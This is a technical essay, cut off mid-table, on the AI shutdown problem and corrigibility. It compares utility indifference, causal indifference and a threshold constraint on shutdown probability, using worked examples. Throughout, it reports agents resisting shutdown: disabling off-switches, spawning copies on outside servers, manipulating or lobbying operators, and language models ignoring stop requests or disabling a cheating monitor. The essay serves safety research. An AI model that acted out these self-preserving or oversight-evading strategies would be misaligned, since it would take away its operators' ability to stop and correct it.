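# Making an AI agent accept shutdown with a threshold constraint, and what this costs in task performance

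## What an agent needs in order to accept shutdown

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when its operators tell it to and otherwise does its job well. Many programs don't pose this problem. As Thornley notes in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero has no knowledge that people could switch it off and no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on the people. The problem arises for agents that plan ahead, have some model of their own situation and can choose among many kinds of action, because some of those actions will make the agent hard to stop.

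An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for instance by switching it off, even if its goals give it reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and a small formal model of shutdown that later work still uses. In 2019, Henrik Åslund and Ryan Carey proposed one way to get an agent to accept shutdown, a threshold under which the agent discards every action that leaves too small a chance of shutting down, then picks the best remaining action for its task.

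### Why a maximiser has reason to avoid shutdown

An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected task utility will sometimes disable its off-switch. The task utility, U_N, scores outcomes by how well the agent's ordinary task gets done. Suppose a job scores 100 if the agent finishes it and 0 if the operators stop it halfway, and the agent estimates a one in ten chance of a stop. Leaving the off-switch alone has an expected value of 90. If disabling the switch prevents a stop but lowers the score by 2, disabling it has an expected value of 98, so the agent disables it. More generally, disabling the switch has the higher expected value whenever the probability of a stop, multiplied by the loss from a stop, exceeds the loss from disabling the switch.

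This calculation hardly depends on what the job is, and the agent doesn't need a drive to survive in order to resist shutdown. As Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent may resist even if it can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues point out that it still ranks its options by the utility function it has, and switching to the intended goal usually scores worse by that function. So an agent with a misspecified task utility (one that scores some outcomes far from what the designers want) has the same reason to resist as an agent with a correct one, even though it is the one the operators most need to stop.

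Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that optimal policies in finite environments tend to avoid shutdown, treated as a state the agent can never leave. If a reward function makes ending up shut down the best outcome, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay for ever makes staying on better. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that disfavours it, and in a large environment it has many. In Pac-Man, a player about to walk into a ghost can continue into a single "game over" state or turn away and reach thousands of possible resting places, so turning away is the best policy for most reward functions. The theorem covers only optimal policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited run. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive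 for trained agents*, extended this argument to goals that an agent learns in training. Under their simplifying assumptions, a fraction n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where n is the number of states it could keep returning to instead.

Those proofs count reward functions, and David Thorstad objects to this method. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that treating every goal that fits the training data as equally likely amounts to assuming that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it has not met. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue that thing. Money would help with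 many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he has other goals.

Both objections seem right as criticisms of forecasts about how often AI systems will resist shutdown, but they do less to weaken the conditional claim that matters to a designer. If an agent maximises only U_N, it will accept shutdown only if U_N happens to contain the right counterweights, and U_N is the part that may be wrong.

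A known exception is a robot that is uncertain what a human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that such a robot, when dealing with a fairly rational human, can have a positive incentive to leave its off-switch working, because a decision to press it is evidence that the robot's plan was bad. But the result depends on the robot being uncertain in the right way. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise notes that an agent uncertain about human values may ignore instructions if its prior beliefs about those values are inaccurate.

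Recent language-model agents mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven models on them, 63,000 times in all. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant replies in the main runs, depending on the dataset, the model put the task ahead of stopping. In a separate group of replies, the stated reason was that the work was nearly finished or only needed submitting. Kimi K3, for instance, confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed shutdown because its finished fix was still "unsubmitted".

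That resembles the coffee argument, but these models do not explicitly maximise a task utility, and the reason a model gives may not be the real cause of its behaviour. The tests also measured only willingness to shut down. A model passed by replying that it would terminate, so nothing it had done earlier in the session could make the shutdown fail.

### The three-step model

An agent's earlier actions are where the 2015 model starts. Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps:

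1. The agent takes one action, a₁, from a finite set.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o, from which it learns which they did.
3. The agent takes one more action, a₂. Some of the available final actions count as shutting down.

The agent has a probability p(o ; a₁) for each observation given its first action, and a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) over complete histories. It solves the problem backwards. For every combination of first action and observation it finds the best final action:

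A₂(a₁, o) = the a₂ that maximises U(a₁, o, a₂)

It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, on the understanding that it will act this way later:

A₁ = the a₁ that maximises Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

The agent's first action can affect shutdown in two ways. It can change the probability that someone presses the button, for example by misleading the programmers. It can also change what happens after a press. If the agent has built a successor with no off-switch, halting its own hardware may achieve very little.

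The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N is their untrusted first attempt at writing down what they want from the agent. U_S is the shutdown utility. In the simplest 2015 version, it is a high constant if the agent shuts down after a button press and a lower constant if it doesn't; here the constants are 1 and 0. This version leaves out the difficulty of specifying how the agent should shut down. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people by halting its machinery at once, but dismantling everything first could keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a ready-made U_S is unrealistic.

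From these functions come two numbers for each first action a:

v_N(a) = E[U_N | no press ; a]

v_S(a) = E[U_S | press ; a]

An action's task value is its expected task utility if nobody presses the button. Its shutdown score is its expected shutdown utility if somebody does. Since U_S is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, the shutdown score is the probability that the agent shuts down once told to. Both numbers are conditional on what happens to the button, so neither depends on how likely a press is.

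The designer's job is to combine U_N and U_S into one function U for the agent to maximise. Soares and colleagues list five desiderata for it:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
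5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

They knew of no function that met all five desiderata, and they saw a tension between the last two. Keeping a growing system stoppable takes time and effort that could have gone into the task, and the word "otherwise" in desideratum 5 doesn't specify how much stoppability or task performance the agent should give up for the other. Telling the agent to stay stoppable "at all costs" wouldn't be a good answer because, they note, it might use valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

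### What is left if the agent cannot influence the button

Much of the later work focused on desiderata 2 and 3. Thornley, for example, restates the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Åslund and Carey's *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* (2019) instead assumes that the agent can neither press the button nor indirectly affect whether anyone else does, so the button only carries a message from the operator to the agent. This is a large assumption, and an agent able to talk to the person at the button would break it, but it isolates a part of the problem that is easy to overlook and leaves three criteria to meet.

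**Shutdown incentive.** After a press, the agent favours courses of action that score highly on U_S. This covers desideratum 1.

**Shutdown ability** means that after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent still has some course of action that scores highly on U_S. This requirement includes desideratum 4 but is broader, because an agent can lose the ability to stop without building any other agent.

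An agent has an **optimisation incentive** if, when nobody presses the shutdown button, it favours actions that score highly on a default objective that takes U_N as an input. This covers desideratum 5. The default objective need not be U_N alone, and the threshold rule will make use of this.

Desiderata 2 and 3 are excluded by assumption. The post makes its comparison with a looser list of four criteria from the opening of the 2015 paper. Shutdown ability corresponds to two items on that list: a tendency to repair safety measures that break, and preserving the programmers' control as the system creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

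An agent can have an incentive to shut down but lack the ability, because the two depend on actions it takes at different times. The incentive concerns the final action, and the designer can supply it by having the agent maximise U_S instead of U_N once it observes a press. Ability depends on the first action, which the agent takes before it knows whether anyone will press. For example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site may be willing to stop later, but if the software ignores stop commands, the cranes will keep moving after the agent has halted. Writing software that responds to stop commands takes extra work, and a U_N-maximiser has no reason to do that work unless it helps with the task.

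Carey and Everitt build the same separation into a more general model. One variable represents the agent's decision to obey, and another represents whether the system and any sub-agents have actually shut down. They call an agent obedient only if an instruction to shut down leads to actual shutdown with probability 1. This is a causal probability, the chance of shutdown if the instruction were set to "shut down" from outside, whereas v_S is conditional on a press having occurred. The two can differ when a common cause, such as a network fault, makes presses more likely and shutdown harder. Apart from such cases, obedience requires a shutdown score of exactly 1, while a threshold allows a lower score.

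### Six ways to run a computing job

A small example shows the conflict between shutdown ability and the optimisation incentive. An agent has a long computing job to run and can choose from six first actions. The numbers in the example are invented.

| First action | Task value (v_N) | Shutdown score (v_S) | What a shutdown command meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start copies on outside servers | 100 | 0.20 | Copies that the command may not reach |
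| B. Run without checkpoints | 80 | 0.60 | Long stages that cannot stop cleanly partway |
| C. Save a checkpoint every hour | 70 | 0.95 | A clean stopping point within the hour |
| D. Save checkpoints continuously | 50 | 0.99 | A clean stopping point almost at once |
| E. Spend most of the time verifying the shutdown path | 10 | 0.999 | A route the agent has tested over and over |
| F. Stay idle | 0 | 1 | Nothing running |

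A checkpoint is a saved copy of the job's state from which the work can resume. The shutdown scores assume that the agent does everything it can to stop once the shutdown button is pressed, so the failures in the third column result from the position its first action left it in. Row B involves a badly arranged job and no new agents. Row A is closer to what people usually fear, and Thornley lists an agent copying itself to new servers as one way of preventing shutdown. Row E is the checking and rechecking from the 2015 paper, and only row F is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense.

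Going down the table, every gain in shutdown score lowers task value, so no row beats another on both. The size of the loss relative to the gain varies a good deal. Moving from B to C raises the probability of shutdown by 0.35 and lowers task value by 10 units, while moving from D to E raises the probability by only 0.009 and lowers task value by 40.

An agent that chooses its first action by task value alone picks A, even if it has a perfect shutdown incentive. When the command comes, it tries to stop but succeeds only one time in five. A's task value of 100 may itself be a mistake. Perhaps U_N counts finished computations but omits the harm done by running unauthorised copies on other people's machines. The operators would then have good reason to press the shutdown button, but the same error would have led the agent to choose the action that makes the button least likely to work.

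## Why adding a reward for shutdown to the task reward is not enough

An agent that considers only task value picks A, so the natural fix is to reward shutdown too. The simplest version gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after the button is pressed. Later designs adjust the reward to the agent's situation, or evaluate shutdown separately from the chance that anyone presses the button. They fix some of the earlier faults, but they can still fail if the error in the task utility is large enough.

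### A fixed reward for shutting down

Soares and colleagues begin with an agent that receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it, the agent receives a reward c for shutting down and less for not shutting down, so it shuts down whatever the value of c. Elsewhere in the model c is 1, but here it can be any number, because its size determines whether the agent, before any press, prefers that the button be pressed or not.

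In the opening example, the agent has a one in ten chance of being stopped and loses 2 for disabling the off-switch. If being stopped now gives a reward of c instead of 0, leaving the switch alone has an expected reward of 90 + 0.1c, and disabling it has an expected reward of 98. The agent therefore disables the switch for any c below 80.

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper is the general form of this result. Suppose the agent has an ordinary action a* and a manipulative action a⁻. The manipulative action lowers task value by χ and raises the probability of no press by δ. If q is the probability of no press after a*, then

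E[U ; a⁻] − E[U ; a*] = δ · (v_N(a⁻) − c) − q · χ

The first term is the agent's gain from ending up more often in the case without a press, and the second is what it loses by manipulating. Lowering c increases the first term without changing the second, so a low enough c always makes the manipulation worthwhile. This happens when c is below v_N(a⁻) − qχ/δ, which for the job is 98 − 18 = 80.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where c is too high and the agent will give up task reward to cause a press. Suppose it can raise the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.6 by alarming its operators, which again lowers its task reward by 2. It does so for any c above 101.6. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that somebody else presses it.

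Any c between 80 and 101.6 makes both manipulations a waste of effort. The 2015 paper's equation 10 gives a balancing value inside that range:

c = the maximum of U_N(a₁, no press, a₂) over all a₁ and a₂

The shutdown reward should match the most task utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 100 for this job. The match needn't be exact when manipulating people loses the agent a lot of utility. But if each manipulation lowers its utility by 0.1 instead of 2, the safe range for the reward shrinks to between 99 and 100.08. The most capable agents matter most, and they will presumably find ways to manipulate people while losing less utility, which leaves the designer the least room for error.

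Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and has perfect foresight. The agent earns 2 for every petrol car it builds until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for every one it builds afterwards. People will press the button after the sixth time step, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied how much the agent earned for each electric car built after the press. At 1.5 or less, the agent lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 or more, to bring it forward. Of the seven values tested, only 2.0 resulted in no lobbying. At that value, an electric car built after the press earns as much as a petrol car built before it.

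People have to calculate the shutdown reward, c, before the agent starts. Holtman notes that if they choose it when they press the shutdown button, the agent can lobby them over the choice. Even a correct value goes out of date when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent winning the lottery. Its expected task utility jumps, so c is now too low and the agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown. If an agent instead suffers a heavy loss, it may decide to get itself shut down.

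Agents that learn by trial and error have the same problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a grid where an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, but can first detour to a button that disables the requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the best route includes the detour. With a reward for accepting requests, the best strategy is to loop back and trigger one. In tests on a version of this grid, agents with small or large rewards for acceptance almost never behaved as intended. In a second task, agents picked fruit and were corrected if they picked unripe fruit under supervision. A large reward for acceptance worked quite well there, but the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it and went for supervised fruit to be corrected.

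The designer of the grid could penalise both refusal and the detour. Hudson points out that the designer would then have to list every way to block a request, and the agent may notice one that people missed. Soares and colleagues (2015) object more strongly that the agent still has a reason to search for one that the list omits. They compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because its design burns the bread, which they say is the wrong next step.

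A large reward for shutdown can also make a correctly programmed agent shut down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analysed a game in which a programming error gives an agent the wrong reward function one time in ten. When the designers add a large reward for shutting down, the agent shuts down whether or not it has the error, and the people it works for get nothing from it.

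Thornley later proved a more general theorem about preferences, not just fixed rewards. Thorstad's account of it lists six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Thorstad doubts that this shows as much as it seems to, because preferences can depend on whether somebody has made a request. His dog's unconditional preference is to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. That seems right about behaviour after a request, but it is less clear that it helps with an agent that sees a request coming and can easily prevent it.

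### Utility indifference

If the right value of c keeps changing, the agent could calculate it for itself. This is the idea behind utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues fit to the three-step model. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction term that depends on its first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁] = v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁)

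The first part of the correction gives the agent the task utility it would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. Its expected utility after a press is therefore v_S + (v_N − v_S) = v_N, the same as without a press, so the agent won't give up any utility to make either case more likely. It still shuts down when told to, because the correction doesn't depend on the final action and so can't change which final action scores best on U_S.

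*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends the technique to agents that make many decisions in a row. Its example is a robot at a concert venue. Early in the evening, the robot hands out wristbands to guests who look over 18, and loses a point if a human check catches a mistake. Later it works at the bar and earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximises its total points gives everyone a wristband and averages 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it judged by looks. A corrective reward at the changeover cancels the points gained from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by looks.

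A large part of this correction's appeal is that the designer can apply it without understanding the original reward in any detail. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction term, so it has no incentive to keep it.

A more serious weakness follows from the algebra. If an action is worth v_N with or without a press, the shutdown score has dropped out of the agent's choice altogether. Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper states the consequence. Let a* have a higher task value than another action a#, and let a# have a higher shutdown score:

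ε = v_N(a*) − v_N(a#) > 0

δ = v_S(a#) − v_S(a*) > 0

The agent prefers a*, however small ε is and however large δ is.

In the computing-job example, the agent therefore picks A. The correction term for A is 100 − 0.20 = 99.8, so the agent expects a total of 100 after a press. For C, the correction is 70 − 0.95 = 69.05 and the total is 70. A's total after a press is 30 units higher, even though the agent would probably fail to stop. The agent would still pick A if A's task value were only 80.01, just above B's.

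Soares and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the construction agent and its heavy machinery. The agent won't spend even a second making the machines respond to a stop command unless doing so also helps with the building work. Including a severe punishment in U_S for machines that keep running after a press doesn't change this, because the correction term rises by as much as the punishment lowers v_S.

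An agent that is compensated for shutting down may still tamper with the shutdown button for a small gain. Carey considers a simple form of indifference, in which shutting down earns the agent whatever it would have expected to earn by carrying on. If bypassing the button slightly lowers its reward, the agent leaves the button alone and the operators can stop it. If it can reuse the button's hardware for a small benefit, it bypasses the button, and then no strategy open to the human has a positive expected value. Holtman found the same sensitivity in the car factory with a correction term in place. The agent didn't tamper with the button when doing so cut that step's production by 1%, but it pressed the button early or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%.

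Holtman thinks engineers can usually build a button that takes a lot of effort to tamper with. That seems plausible for a single button, but it would be much harder for every machine, program and subcontracted job that an agent might start.

Holtman also disputes part of the 2015 conclusion. Soares and colleagues placed the agent's utility function outside the modelled world, where nothing could damage it, so their agent had no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent tends to preserve all of it, including the part that governs shutdown. According to Holtman, this agent meets all five desiderata in a large class of possible worlds. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will rewrite itself so that it no longer accepts shutdown, but it doesn't address the building site example, where the agent can write careless software for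 the cranes without changing its own goals. Holtman's later work also includes an agent that provably meets the desiderata and is still less corrigible than one would like.

Hudson proposes a related remedy. The designer lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty, scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Taking extra steps to disable the correction requests would only lower the agent's score, and the bonus leads it to accept them. Hudson also tried this on three language models by describing the modified goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut down any model it caught planning to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the modified goal.

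That has a large effect on the agent's willingness to be stopped, but it does less to preserve the ability to shut the agent down, because the agent still ranks its ordinary actions by their value to the original goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. An extended version adds a penalty for creating agents that can't be corrected, but it assumes the designer knows which actions create them.

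### A coin toss and the incentive to "manage the news"

Under utility indifference, an agent ranks its first actions by the task utility it expects given that nobody presses the shutdown button. If the agent can reach the button, it can raise this expected utility by arranging for a press whenever things go badly, because the expectation then excludes those cases.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The agent gets a task utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected task utility given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It can also build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

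The agent behaves as if committing to press the shutdown button after bad news would prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as a policy of "managing the news". The fault gets worse as the stakes rise. Such an agent would take a wild gamble with a tiny chance of success if it could have itself shut down whenever the gamble failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to acting destructively after any disappointment so that people would press the button. If it expected people to shut it down after what it regards as very good luck, it would have a reason to change those people.

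Armstrong and O'Rourke help show where this goes wrong. They prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some event occurs acts exactly as if the event could never occur. They call this effective disbelief, and it can be useful when a designer wants an agent to ignore the event. But their proof requires that the agent can't influence the event's probability, and an agent that can build an arm can influence it.

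*Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* assumes that the agent can't affect the button, which would rule out the arm example. Theorem 6 would still apply, because it holds even if the agent's actions have no effect on the chance of a press.

### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might cure the coin problem. Causal indifference puts the suggestion into practice. It scores each action as if something outside the agent's world had set the button, first to "not pressed" and then to "pressed", and adds the two results. In the notation of Carey and Everitt, adapted to the terms used here, the agent maximises

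E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The symbol do(...) means setting the button by force rather than observing its state. If the agent can't influence the button, and nothing else connects a press with the outcome, the two terms are v_N and v_S. The agent then maximises v_N(a) + v_S(a), or v_N(a) + k · v_S(a) if the designer multiplies the shutdown score by a penalty weight k.

This removes the reason to build the arm. Forcing the button to stay up gives no information about how the coin landed, so the expected task utility is 5 with or without the arm, and building the arm uses materials. This also gives the agent some reason to preserve its ability to shut down, because software that leaves the cranes running after a stop command lowers v_S, and no correction term makes up the loss.

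Carey and Everitt say that causal indifference improves on utility indifference by requiring less. Utility indifference produces an obedient agent only if every first action that is best for the task leaves the agent able to stop, whereas causal indifference needs just one available course of action that preserves this ability. They prove that if such a course of action exists, and the operator stays well enough informed to ask for shutdown when it is needed, some value of k makes the agent shut down with certainty when told to.

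In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Jessica Taylor (2016) simulates the outside force with a random draw that has three outcomes. With a very small probability, an invisible mechanism jams the button so that nobody can press it. With the same small probability, a mechanism presses it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally, but the agent's objective gives these normal cases no weight. In the other two cases, physical force has no effect on the button, so the agent gains nothing by pressing or guarding it. But the agent is now planning for a strange and very unlikely world, and Taylor describes two ways this goes wrong.

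One problem is that the agent makes bad bets. In the cases the agent cares about, the button's position doesn't depend on what the operators want or how hard they push, so it may accept a bet that the button will stay up after somebody has pushed it, which nearly always loses in the real world.

The other problem arises when people fall back on cruder methods. Suppose the operators push the button, nothing happens, and they try to stop the agent with bombs. A reliable button would make this rare, but button failure is one of the few cases the agent plans for, and bombs would reduce its task utility in that case. The agent therefore has a reason to make sure in advance that people won't resist when the button fails, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. The operators could promise not to use bombs, but Taylor considers that solution brittle and unrealistic.

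Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep its operator well informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which manipulation may stop a person from asking for shutdown when they want it. If manipulating the person also brings a small task reward, an agent with either form of indifference chooses to do so. The person's expected utility is then −1/4, which is no better than shutting the system down.

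All of these problems depend on how people and buttons respond to each other, or on the agent's influence over the person at the button. Åslund and Carey's objection in *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* would remain even if a designer could deal with these problems by other means, such as a tamper-proof channel and an operator the agent can't talk to.

### How an error in the task utility outweighs the shutdown term

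Suppose that an action b is very bad for shutdown ability, and that U_N contains a mistake that gives b an enormous task value. An agent that maximises v_N + k · v_S prefers b to another action a whenever

v_N(b) − v_N(a) > k · (v_S(a) − v_S(b))

Shutdown scores lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side can never exceed k. If the task utility has no upper limit, neither does the left-hand side, so for any k the designer picks, a large enough error in U_N would make b the agent's best choice. Åslund and Carey claim only that a designer who can't trust U_N can't rule out such an action, not that one exists in every environment.

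In the computing job, the shutdown term has little effect when k = 1, with A scoring 100.2 and C scoring 70.95. C gains 0.75 in shutdown score over A but loses 30 units of task value, so the agent prefers C to A only when k is greater than 30/0.75 = 40. The same calculation for each later pair of actions gives the other boundaries.

| Penalty weight (k) | Choice with the original task values | Choice if U_N scores A at 10,000 |
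|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | A | A |
| 40 to 500 | C | A |
| 500 to about 4,444 | D | A |
| About 4,444 to 10,000 | E | A |
| 10,000 to 12,500 | F | A |
| Above 12,500 | F | F |

The agent won't choose B at any value of k, because B beats A only when k is above 50, and C already beats B once k is above about 29. A designer who would accept B's 0.60 chance of shutdown and task value of 80 therefore can't get them by adjusting k, though the threshold rule can select B.

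In the middle column, a wide range of k makes the agent choose C, and k = 200 would work. The last column assumes that U_N overvalues the copies on outside servers and gives A a task value of 10,000. At k = 200 the agent then chooses A again. Raising k doesn't fix this, because A stays ahead until k passes 10,000/0.8 = 12,500, and by then F scores higher than every useful action, so the agent does nothing.

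If the error in U_N is small enough, some values of k still make the agent do useful work. If U_N scored A at 1,000, the agent would switch to D once k passed about 1,203 and would keep doing useful work until k reached about 4,444, after which it would spend most of its time on verification. Once the mistaken score exceeds 8,000, the agent either runs the copies or does nothing, whatever the value of k. The designer would have to know roughly how large the worst error could be, and a shutdown button is needed because nobody knows this.

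This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's proof that a suitable k exists. Their proof takes the task utility as given and then finds a k to match, whereas Åslund and Carey fix k and then ask what an unforeseen error could do. The k in the proof depends on the task utility: it is sufficient if it exceeds twice the best task value divided by the smallest non-zero chance of failing to shut down. For the original six actions, this bound is 200/0.001 = 200,000, which is cautious because 10,000 is already enough. If A's task value is 10,000, the bound rises to 20 million.

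Holtman found a similar exchange rate in a simulation where a visitor offers the factory agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying against the button. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. Since a petrol car earns 2, the penalty only raised the number of cars needed by 5,000, and a large enough offer would still succeed. Holtman warns against making the penalty enormous, because in a richer world the agent would then divert a lot of its resources into protecting its reward function from remote hazards such as giant meteorites, much as the agent in row E spends its time testing the shutdown path.

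Åslund and Carey see two ways to prevent an error in U_N from outweighing the shutdown term. The designer can keep the task utility within fixed bounds, so that a large enough k is enough even in the worst case, or can stop adding the two terms and instead exclude actions with low shutdown scores before comparing the task values of the rest.

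## The threshold rule, step by step

Åslund and Carey concentrate on the second way. Before its first action, their agent does three things:

1. It estimates the shutdown score, v_S(a), of every available action a.
2. It discards every action whose score is below the threshold θ.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest task value, v_N(a).

In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

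E[U_N | do(no press) ; a]

subject to

E[U_S | do(press) ; a] ≥ θ

Causal indifference adds these two expectations together. The threshold rule keeps them separate, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much task utility a given chance of shutdown is worth. The designer still has to choose θ, but θ is a probability, and its meaning doesn't depend on how large or mistaken the task values are.

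Åslund and Carey describe the first stage as satisficing, which means securing enough of something and then stopping. In the computing-job example, an agent that maximized its shutdown score first would always stay idle, because idling scores 1 and careful verification scores only 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent can save hourly checkpoints and proceed with the job.

Satisficing suits shutdown because preparing to stop usually takes a limited amount of work. *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* also considers a button that switches the agent to a corrected task instead of turning it off. If the new task were manufacturing or research, the agent could always prepare for it more, and its present task would suffer.

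An awkward feature of the rule is that it ignores any further shutdown score once an action has passed the threshold. Suppose better scheduling raised the task value of hourly checkpoints (C) to 79.99. At θ = 0.5, the agent would still choose to run without checkpoints (B), which has a task value of 80, giving up 0.35 of shutdown score to gain 0.01 of task value. Utility indifference has the same fault, but for all actions rather than only those that pass a threshold.

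### The switch after a press

An action that passes the threshold leaves the agent able to shut down, and the incentive to do so comes from a switch in what the agent maximises:

U(a₁, no press, a₂) = U_N(a₁, no press, a₂)

U(a₁, press, a₂) = U_S(a₁, press, a₂)

Soares and colleagues described this switch as a straightforward way to combine the two functions. Their agent also used the combined function to choose its first action, so the shutdown reward needed a balancing value. Under the threshold rule, the switch applies only to the final action, so the designer doesn't have to find a balancing value.

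The estimates in step 1 also depend on the switch. To estimate v_S for hourly checkpoints, the agent must predict what it will do after a press. The estimate is 0.95 because the agent expects to be maximising U_S by then. If it expected to continue the job, the estimate would be close to 0. An action that deletes the switch therefore has a very low shutdown score, and the agent discards it. This improves on the correction term that Armstrong and O'Rourke analysed, which the agent had no incentive to keep.

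### Why the button is set from outside

Both expectations are calculated with the button's state set by intervention, as in causal indifference. One reason is to stop the agent from managing the news, as it did with the mechanical arm in the coin toss. An agent that conditioned on a press could build a device that presses the button whenever the computing job is between stages. That would raise the probability of shutdown given a press without making an operator's own command any more likely to work.

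Another reason is that the agent may be wrong about how likely a press is. If it is certain that nobody will press the button, the expectation given a press is undefined, but the expectation under a forced press is still defined. Carey (2018), in *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, examined a design in which the agent learned from its surroundings how likely a press was and prepared accordingly. This agent would stop preparing for shutdown if a faulty model led it to believe that no press was coming. Carey called this a fatal objection, since the button is meant to halt a malfunctioning AI.

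Carey's remedy was to guarantee the forced press a minimum weight in the agent's objective, whatever the agent observes. A large enough task value can still outweigh this minimum. The 2019 threshold instead sets a minimum score, which fixes how likely shutdown has to be.

The forced version also has a drawback, because it can overstate how often real presses succeed. Suppose a network fault occurs one time in ten, operators press the button half the time during a fault and a tenth of the time otherwise, and shutdown works half the time during a fault and always works without one. Forcing a press gives a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which passes a threshold of 0.9. But 36% of real presses come during a fault, so only about 82% of real presses succeed. A designer who expects such faults could require the action to reach θ during a fault as well as on average.

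The agent also ignores signs that a press is coming. Chris Olah came up with the idea of maximising something while disregarding one's effect through a chosen channel, and Jessica Taylor formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. A comment there gives a simple case. A coin lands heads or tails, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin came up heads. Paperclips have value only after a press and staples only without one. The agent sees the coin, so it could make the valuable product every time. But it always makes whichever product is worth more, because it treats the button as if something else had forced it up or down, and the coin gives no information about a button set that way.

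If a threshold agent sees an operator reach for the shutdown button, its two expectations don't change, and it carries on with the best admissible action for U_N. It should still be able to stop when the button is pressed, which is all the threshold requires. The commenter wanted an agent that would instead notice people preparing to shut it down, conclude that its goal was probably wrong and start winding down early.

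### The computing job with a threshold

The agent's choice in the computing-job example depends on θ as follows.

| Threshold (θ) | Admissible actions | Choice | Task value | Choice if U_N scores A at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | A to F | A. Copies on outside servers | 100 | A |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.60 | B to F | B. No checkpoints | 80 | B |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.95 | C to F | C. Hourly checkpoints | 70 | C |
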